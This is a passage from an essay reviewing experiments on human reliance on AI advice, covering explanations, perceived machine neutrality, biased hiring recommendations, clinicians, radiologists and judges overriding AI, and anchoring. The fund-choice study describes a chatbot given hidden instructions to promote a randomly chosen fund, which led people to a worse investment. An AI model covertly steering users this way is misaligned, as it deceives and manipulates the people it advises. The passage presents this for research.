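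In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Their reliance on its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos gives the example of an earlier reading task. Examining the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task oneself, so it is unsurprising that people just accepted the answer.

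On this view, clear writing makes an argument easier to check when the reader has evidence to check it against, which may be one reason the language model's explanations beat the experts' on the logic questions. Without that evidence, clear writing can mislead, because it makes the argument easier to accept without making it easier to test.

Many explanations don't make checking much easier, so their benefits are small. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that people's decisions did not improve significantly when a language model analyzed how each piece of information might have contributed to an AI's recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*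 reports that explanations that drew attention to gender prompted overrides without improving them.

Links to sources let people check an answer, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5% for those who had none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

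## How apparent neutrality lends authority

In the MIT Solve experiment, a bare recommendation raised agreement with GPT-4 about as much as one with a written rationale, so fluent wording can't be the only source of AI suggestions' authority. People may also follow a machine because they believe it has no interests or prejudices and takes no side. Researchers have good evidence that many people think of machines this way, but much less evidence that the belief changes people's decisions. Some people may follow a biased suggestion simply because it suits them.

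### The machine heuristic

Perceived neutrality differs from perceived competence and from actual impartiality. Suppose someone wants to know what their house is worth. An estate agent knows the market but wants the sale, and a stranger with no stake in it doesn't know prices. An online valuation tool may seem both knowledgeable and neutral. But if an estate agency runs the tool, the agency may have set the estimates high to attract sellers.

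A system can also be biased without serving anyone's interests, for instance if its developers trained it on records of biased decisions. Its suggestions can then be less fair than the choices of the people whose prejudices it was supposed to avoid. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's matches, and more deliberation made their lists fairer.

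The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a source is objective, accurate and free of ideology because it seems to be a machine. In 2019 Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people make an airline reservation through an automated or a human agent. People were more willing to give their credit card details to the automated agent, especially if they already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans.

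This shortcut mixes neutrality with competence. A customer might trust the program because they see it as neutral, with no use for a stolen card number, or because they expect it to store the number more safely, which is a belief about its competence.

### Reactions to discrimination by an algorithm

Experiments on discrimination come closer to isolating the belief that machines are unprejudiced. In 2021 Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli showed people decisions that had produced gender or racial disparities, and told them that either a human or an algorithm had made the decisions. People were less likely to see bias in the algorithm's decisions. They thought an algorithm applies its rules without regard to who is being judged, and so treats everyone equally. Members of the groups that suffer discrimination thought so too. People who read about the algorithm were also more likely to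 endorse the stereotypes behind the disparity and less willing to act against it.

The belief that a fixed formula is neutral is partly right, because it will give two identical CVs the same score, while a tired recruiter may not. But a formula that awards points for unbroken employment puts many mothers at a disadvantage, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, including one with technology workers. When people knew that discrimination had occurred, they were less outraged if an algorithm had done it than if a person had, because they attributed less prejudice to the algorithm. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm, rather than employees, had reduced inequality.

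Milder outrage may be reasonable, since an algorithm has no malice and people reasonably save their strongest anger for those who do. But it is a mistake to infer from the absence of malice that the outcome was fair. The participants in both sets of studies were also judging other people's decisions, and people can respond to AI advice quite differently when the decision is their own. These results therefore don't show that people follow a machine because they think it is unprejudiced.

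### A chatbot with a bonus at stake

If people follow AI advice because they think it disinterested, telling them that someone profits from it should weaken its influence. Greubel and colleagues tested this in their experiment with two virtual index funds. Participants first chose how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, then picked a fund. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. For someone investing *x* units per period, the final values are proportional to

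(*x* − 2) × 0.91 and (*x* − 6) × 0.97

so the first fund is better below about 67 units and the second is better above that, whatever the market does. At 50 units the figures are 43.7 and 42.7, and at 100 units they are 89.2 and 91.2.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, had hidden instructions to promote one randomly chosen fund. In one version the researchers presented the chatbot neutrally. In another they said that it came from the participant's bank and that another participant, standing in for the bank, would get a bonus that depended on the choice of fund. Human advisers also had a bonus at stake, and investors knew this.

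| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The disclosure about the bank did not significantly change the chatbot's influence, although the researchers had predicted it would. The chatbot also swayed people who would have done well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 units per period, 88% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when either version of the chatbot promoted the worse one.

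Because the researchers chose the promoted fund at random, a recommendation by itself did not indicate which fund was better. If the neutral chatbot promoted each fund equally often, the people who used it would choose correctly about 61% of the time, slightly less than people without advice. Yet the recommendation moved their choices by more than 50 percentage points.

These results may mean that people see a machine as neutral even after learning who profits from it, but the vague disclosure and small stakes could also explain them. Investors never learned how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it. By the researchers' payment formula, someone who invested all their income lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse fund, so investors had little reason to examine the bank's motives.

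The chatbot may also have argued better. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it whether the adviser was human. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the gap in success between AI and human advisers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which was no longer significant. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, gave similar results. When the researchers also adjusted for features of the language, such as its tone, a gap of 6.3 points remained. The human advisers' messages were somewhat easier to read, so readability doesn't explain the chatbot's success.

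These ratings suggest that the arguments mattered more than the AI label, although the experiment didn't vary the two separately. The professionals, who advised only 200 investors, did nearly as well as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund, which makes it seem even less likely that people give machines special authority.

The result raises a problem for disclosure rules. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves. If people assume machines are impartial, telling them that an adviser is a machine could make some of them less suspicious of it.

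### Hiring with a biased recommender

Bias against a group is harder to notice than a bad fund, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how people respond to such recommendations. They asked 528 Americans to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and their names and memberships in student or heritage groups signalled their race. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped conceal the study's purpose.

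Each participant first chose candidates without AI, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose degree of bias varied. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs, then reversed it for some participants to favour non-white candidates. The table gives the estimated chance that participants picked more white than non-white candidates.

| Candidates the AI recommended | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
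|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| More often white | 75% | 70% |
| More often non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that when an AI's hiring recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the AI recommended candidates from only one group, people resisted slightly. Wilson says in the article that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

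This is strong evidence that human involvement doesn't remove an AI's bias. It is weaker evidence that participants judged poorly, because the candidates were equally qualified and participants had to favour one group or the other. Someone who used the AI to break the tie made no mistake about any individual candidate. The unfairness appears only across many decisions, so a recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time may never notice it.

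The experiment also can't show that people followed the AI because they thought it was neutral, since nobody received the same recommendations from a human. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, advice to interview only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs made a mostly white selection 44.6% less likely than it was with no advice. Trust in an objective expert doesn't easily explain this. These participants may have wanted to finish quickly, or welcomed any reason to choose between equal candidates.

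Before choosing candidates, half of the participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. The university reports that taking the test first reduced bias by 13%. The effect is uncertain. The order of the tasks mattered overall, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

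The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc proposed a different account, which they call selective adherence. On this view, people follow algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype they already hold and are more willing to set it aside when it doesn't, rather than deferring to algorithms in general.

They tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction more readily when it gave low marks to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no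 significant difference, so the algorithm's apparent neutrality doesn't seem to have persuaded them.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't defer to the algorithm either, but they also showed no sign of selective adherence. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but only one of the two experiments that tested for selective adherence found evidence of it.

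Other research suggests that people's prejudices affect how they use algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments by Green and Chen in which people showed racial bias when they incorporated algorithmic advice into their predictions.

The American hiring results don't fit this pattern. People followed recommendations for only white candidates about as often as recommendations for only non-white candidates, whether the jobs were well or badly paid. In an exploratory analysis, people who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by about 49% toward advice that ran against stereotypes, but by only 4% toward advice that matched them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias was easier to recognise when it matched stereotypes.

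Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. The Dutch participants had evidence that the prediction was wrong, so they needed a reason to believe it anyway, which a stereotype could provide. The hiring participants had no evidence against the AI's choices and lost nothing by following them in either direction. People may also have become more eager to avoid discriminating, which would lead them to accept advice in favour of minority candidates and be wary of advice against them.

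### Making the same advice look neutral or biased

Researchers can test whether apparent neutrality matters by changing how neutral a system looks without changing what it recommends. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) describes a study that did almost exactly this. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for accuracy. An AI gave its prediction, but its errors followed stereotypes, and it tended to mistake female professors for teachers.

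The researchers built two models that made identical predictions for these biographies using completely different words. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other on gendered words. Some participants saw the predictions with one model's important words highlighted, and others saw them with no explanation. The advice was therefore equally biased in every group, but it looked much more objective when the highlighted words were about the job.

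According to the McCombs School of Business, people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words concerned gender, and they rated it as less fair. But they were no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They classified more women as professors whether or not the women were professors, which made error rates more equal between men and women without improving accuracy. When the highlighted words concerned the job, people's choices reinforced the stereotype and widened the gap in error rates.

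People were therefore less likely to correct a biased system when it appeared neutral, though the effect on overrides was modest. The comparison doesn't isolate neutrality perfectly, because a model that guesses someone's occupation from the word "she" looks incompetent as well as prejudiced. Ignoring gender also doesn't necessarily make a model fair. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that including sensitive information can sometimes help disadvantaged groups.

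### When people would rather not know

Participants in the biography experiment had to see the explanations, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people avoid them. Chan's participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of who would default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. If an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit.

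When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance, in which people avoid information that would make them uncomfortable doing what benefits them. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Tedium apparently wasn't the reason for it, since financial explanations would be tedious too.

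A second experiment suggests that some people also neglect explanations by mistake. Participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and improved their decisions, because they didn't think through how they would use what they learned. This mistake could add to the avoidance in the loan experiment, but it doesn't easily explain why the avoidance depended on whether the explanation might reveal discrimination.

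The loan officers' avoidance of explanations suggests that some of them suspected the system was biased and preferred not to have this confirmed, since people who are certain that a machine is impartial have no reason to fear learning how it works. For these officers, the system was useful partly because it let them make a profitable decision without having to see it as discriminatory.

### Telling deference from a convenient excuse

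Someone who defers to a machine because it seems neutral and someone who uses it as an excuse may approve exactly the same loans. To tell them apart, an experiment would need to give people identical advice from a machine and from a human expert, and vary whether following it suits them. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Source of the advice | Followed when it suits the person | Followed when it doesn't |
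|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 60% | 40% |
| Machine, if people defer to its neutrality | 70% | 50% |
| Machine, if it serves as an excuse | 70% | 40% |

People who defer to a source because it seems neutral should be swayed more by its advice whichever way it points, whereas people looking for an excuse should be swayed more only by advice that suits them. If the results were the same for the machine and the expert, people would just be favouring advice that suits them, whoever gives it. The second Dutch experiment looks most like this, except that people favoured advice that fit stereotypes.

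Stereotypes are an imperfect stand-in for what people want, because someone who sincerely believes a stereotype will also find advice that matches it more credible. Paying randomly chosen participants for a particular outcome would separate what they want from what they believe. The experiment could also offer everyone a free report on whether the adviser is biased. People who rely on the adviser's neutrality should be willing to read the report and follow the advice less if it reveals bias. People who want an excuse should tend to decline the report, particularly when the advice benefits them.

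Publishing an audit of a biased system may be enough to change the behaviour of a loan officer who believed the system was fair, but it will have little effect on one who prefers not to read it.

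## Whether professionals refuse the right suggestions

Most of the experiments so far tested members of the public, often on questions they knew little about. People who defend optional AI advice usually have professionals in mind, such as a radiologist or a judge who knows the work well enough to notice when a program is wrong. The share of suggestions that professionals override doesn't show whether they reject the bad ones, though a hospital might cite a figure such as a fifth as proof that its doctors think for themselves.

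Suppose a program gives yes-or-no recommendations in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them, and that two doctors each override it 20 times. The first doctor overrides 12 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones, and so makes 84 correct decisions, 4 more than the program. The second overrides 8 wrong ones and 12 right ones, and so makes 76, 4 fewer than the program.

When there are only two options, the change in the number of correct decisions is

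wrong recommendations overridden − right recommendations overridden

so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are justified. The second doctor falls short of this despite having some skill. Someone who picked 20 cases at random would catch about 4 errors and end up with 68 correct decisions. He is twice as good as that at finding errors, and he would still do better by copying the program. The standard also gets harder to meet as programs improve. If the program were right in 95 cases, a doctor who overrode 20 of them would make things worse even after catching every error.

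### Clinicians who keep their first answer

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four studies with more than 300 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. The clinicians looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, read heart traces (ECGs), looked for spinal fractures on X-rays or judged short endoscopy videos. They always answered on their own first, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. Three of the four AIs were simulations, and all four were right between 70% and 80% of the time.

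To separate the AI's influence from agreement that already existed, the researchers sorted decisions by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right, and calculated several measures from the counts. Two are ratios of odds. One compares how often clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they resisted that advice. The other compares how often they kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they accepted the correction. The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI from the first answer to the final one, corrected for chance agreement.

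| Study | Final answers matching the AI | Answers changed | Gave in to wrong advice, relative to resisting it | Refused right advice, relative to accepting it | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.02 | 6.94 | 0.00 |
| All | 79% | 8% | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0.14 |

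Final answers matched the AI 79% of the time, but clinicians switched to its answer in only 7% of cases. They resisted wrong advice about five times as often as they followed it, and refused right advice about twice as often as they accepted it. Most changes were improvements, and accuracy had a net rise of roughly 3 percentage points. The overall figures mostly describe the endoscopy study, which supplied 12,000 of the decisions. Only seven orthopaedists took part in the X-ray study, so its unusually good results are weak evidence.

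The MRI radiologists look extremely stubborn, but they lost little accuracy by it compared with copying the AI. They were right 79% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time, so when they disagreed, either was about equally likely to be right. The ECG readers refused a much smaller share of right advice but probably lost more accuracy by it, because they were right only 56% of the time alone and their AI was right 70% of the time. Refusing often is therefore a problem mainly when the adviser is clearly better than the person, or when the person could tell which disagreements to concede.

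Campagner and colleagues also calculate what they call appropriate influence:

1 − (1 − observed rate of appropriate reliance) / (1 − rate expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The MRI study scored −0.59 and the four studies together scored −0.05. These scores are probably too low. When the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician then became more confident, so it counts as a failure if the clinician was already certain or their confidence didn't change. The chance model, however, assumes that confidence always rises or falls. In the MRI study the AI and the final answer were both right about two-thirds of the time, so steady confidence alone could have produced much of the negative score.

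### Physicians and planted errors

Asking these clinicians for a first answer may itself have made them more resistant to advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) instead let physicians consult ChatGPT's recommendations at any point. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could also use ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

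NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* compares physicians who received sound recommendations from ChatGPT with physicians who received some flawed ones. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The first group scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

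This shows that the training did not fully protect physicians from errors, but it does not show that flawed advice was worse for them than no advice, because Qazi and colleagues had no group without ChatGPT. In the three affected cases, one group received a wrong recommendation and the other received a right one, so some of the gap would have appeared even if the wrong recommendations had misled nobody.

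*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment that compared clinicians' treatment decisions with and without an AI prediction. When the AI was inaccurate, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without seeing its prediction and 50% of the time after seeing it. Wrong advice therefore displaced some right decisions, though most clinicians who would have been right alone probably stayed right.

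An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was fictitious and the researchers had given it a high error rate, so the experiment is better evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts than of how often this happens in a clinic.

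Experience seems to protect people from bad advice, but experienced people can also gain less from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved less experienced physicians' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but not specialists' diagnoses. Much of the improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased. In the ECG study, novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to match the AI, while experts changed theirs in fewer than a tenth.

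### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

The studies above treat a suggestion as something to accept or refuse. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists for probabilities instead, which let them examine how professionals combine an AI's view with their own. The 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists.

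The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap between the two by 18%, but they did not become more accurate on average. Their assessments improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did make the radiologists more accurate.

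Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own judgment, as two of the researchers later did with fact-checkers. A perfect reasoner would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. Underweighting the AI's evidence can't explain why they sometimes did worse with the AI, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

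The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were all new information, but part of it repeated what they already knew from looking at the same image. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it, and a radiologist alone would have said 20%. The AI's figure is well above the base rate, so it looks like new evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would now say about 30%. But the AI's prediction may reflect a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and partly discounted. In that case the prediction adds little, and may even be reassuring because it isn't higher.

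In 22.5% of assessments, the radiologist should have shifted their judgement in the opposite direction from the one the AI's prediction seemed to point in. Seeing the prediction made these assessments worse on average. Even a sceptical, attentive radiologist can make this mistake, so urging radiologists to be more critical would not necessarily prevent it. The researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction.

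Still, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Martin (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* to see who gained. He measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy without AI. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average has no gap.

Among radiologists who were about equally accurate alone, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in this self-knowledge went with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points. That is small, but about as large as the average gain, from 90.1% to 90.6% accuracy across the 15 findings that Martin included. The result makes sense, because radiologists need a fair idea of how likely they are to be wrong when deciding whether to defer to the AI. However, the association weakened and lost statistical significance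 when Martin measured self-knowledge in other ways.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Researchers can ask specialists to check a radiologist's reading, but they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, and they often override the recommendation.

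The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This matters because a strict judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct, such as missed court dates or new arrests, even without being good at predicting it. A judge who releases 70% of defendants should be compared with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest scores.

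Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behaviour of people released by lenient judges therefore shows how those detained by strict judges would probably have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate misconduct among everyone below a given score. This required extrapolation, but several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

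Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Roughly 20%, like the second doctor in the earlier example, had some skill at finding errors but not enough to justify their overrides.

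These successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

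Less successful judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, which did not reduce misconduct. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence about the causes as suggestive, and nobody has shown that teaching other judges to consider the same factors as the successful ones would make them as good.

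### Giving every suggestion the same weight

To refuse well, people must adjust how much weight they give a suggestion based on what they privately know. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong report that participants in their product-demand experiment tended not to do this, a habit they call naïve advice-weighting.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products, and the manager expects to sell 140 of each. She is guessing about the first product, but she knows that a local school plans to buy 40 extra units of the second, which the algorithm's data doesn't include. The shop sells 100 units of the first and 140 of the second. If she gives the algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.5 for both products, she predicts 120 for each and is off by 20 units each time. If she gives it a weight of 1 for the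 first product and 0 for the second, she is right about both.

The radiology experiment suggests that professionals may do something similar. Radiologists who had read the clinical history had information the AI lacked, which was a reason to give its predictions less weight. Yet the predictions moved radiologists toward the AI by about the same amount whether or not they had the history. This isn't conclusive, because the history improved their accuracy by only about 4%, so the ideal reduction in weight may have been too small to detect.

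If people give advice a nearly constant weight, telling them to trust an AI more or less will not help them much. It would shift the weight in every case, so they would follow more of both the right and the wrong suggestions, or fewer of both.

### Overrides that serve another aim

So far, a good override has meant one that makes a decision more accurate. That test is reasonable for bail in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, because judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct. But many other professional decisions have more than one purpose.

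Even when everyone agrees on the purpose, some errors matter more than others. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist regards an unnecessary follow-up as half as bad as a missed condition. If an unnecessary follow-up counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed condition counts as 2. When the chance that the condition is present is *p*, following up has an expected harm of 1 − *p* and doing nothing has an expected harm of 2*p*, so following up is better whenever *p* is above one-third. Suppose an AI gives a patient a 40% chance of having the condition and labels the image "negative". A radiologist who orders a follow-up anyway will be wrong in 60% of such cases, but the expected harm is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for doing nothing. Counting correct decisions would make her look worse than the AI even though she is serving patients better.

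Sentencing involves a deeper disagreement about aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines Virginia, which began giving judges risk scores for some felony cases in the early 2000s. In response, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

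Part of the reason was that judges consistently showed leniency to young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Youth was one of the factors that raised the risk score most, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence, because many people think the young are less to blame for what they do. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary, their chances of reoffending are 40% and 20%, and there is only one prison place. A judge who wants only to prevent crime would imprison the 19-year-old, while a judge who also cares about blame might imprison the 45-year-old. The second judge has made a mistake if reoffending is the only measure, but the law allows sentences to reflect blame as well as risk.

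Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overstated how often judges predict wrongly. Their evidence can't show what any particular judge was thinking, and a judge who underestimated how often young people reoffend would make some of the same decisions as one who knew the risk and accepted it. If both saw accurate reoffending rates for young defendants, only the judge who had underestimated the risk should become less lenient.

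Other aims also can't justify every override that lowers accuracy. A judge can openly state a principle of leniency toward the young and apply it to every young defendant, but no such principle justifies detaining a low-risk defendant because of what someone else did in an earlier case.

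## How a suggestion acts on people who do not accept it

Counting overrides only records whether a person followed or discarded each suggestion. The third premise of the argument that the person still decides is that a discarded suggestion has no effect on that person. Experiments on pricing, sepsis treatment, word puzzles and essay writing cast doubt on this premise, although few of them look separately at people who rejected a suggestion outright.

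A rejected suggestion could affect someone in at least four ways. Suppose an AI tells an editor to cut a 2,000-word article to 1,000 words, and she thinks this is far too drastic. She might still cut it to 1,400 words when she would otherwise have left it at 1,800. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull toward a number someone has seen. The suggestion might also narrow the options she considers to cuts in length, so that she never thinks of reordering the article. It might change how much evidence she requires, so that she needs less convincing to cut a paragraph. And the next week, without consulting the AI, she might cut another article more heavily than she used to.

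The effect of a suggestion on people who reject it is hard to measure because they choose whether to reject it. Researchers can decide at random who sees a suggestion, but the people who turn it down may be those who disagreed with it most or knew the subject best. Comparing them with people who saw no suggestion mixes the effect of the suggestion with those differences. Comparing everyone who saw a suggestion with everyone who didn't is safer, but the first group then includes people who accepted it.

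### Anchoring

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, so any shift toward it was a mistake.

An AI's estimate usually contains information, so moving toward it may be sensible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, which it calls moderate anchoring. But that weight is about right if the AI was as accurate as the experts. They gave the advice more weight under time pressure, which could also be reasonable if hurrying made their own judgment worse.

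Two market games provide better evidence that advice can influence people who don't follow it. In the first, reported in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025), 107 people acted as sellers. In each of ten rounds, three sellers named a price between 10 and 100. Only the seller with the lowest price made a sale, so each had a reason to undercut the others until the price reached 10. An algorithm recommended prices that averaged 55.

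Sellers set prices further and further below the advice as the game went on, but hardly ever above it. Those who received individual recommendations priced above them only 3.6% of the time. To estimate how often this would happen if sellers ignored the advice, the researchers shuffled the recommendations between rounds 100,000 times, which gave an average of 10.8%. They conclude that the advice acted as a soft ceiling.

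This analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't necessarily show a bias. A seller who expects rivals to follow the advice has good reason to charge less than the recommended price. Some of the gap may also come from sellers who accepted the advice. A seller who always charged exactly the recommended price would never exceed it, but would often appear to do so after the shuffling.

In the second game, 129 people in groups of three chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price fell as total output rose:

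price = 100 − total output

profit = (price − 1) × own output

If all three pursue their own interest, each produces 24.75 units, the price is 25.75 and each earns about 613. If each limits production to 16.5 units, the price rises to 50.50 and each earns about 817, at their customers' expense. For some groups, the algorithm recommended 8.25 units less than the most profitable response to what the other two had just produced.

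These players did not move closer to the algorithm's biased recommendations over the game, but the recommendations probably still led them to produce less. By the researchers' fitted trend, they ended up producing about 21 units each, compared with about 28 for players without advice, and they earned more. Rebholz and colleagues compare this with RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords and allegedly helped them raise rents together.

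### Treatments next to the recommended one

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affects these choices. In the study, 228 American critical care physicians each received four to six difficult cases based on real patients, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case.

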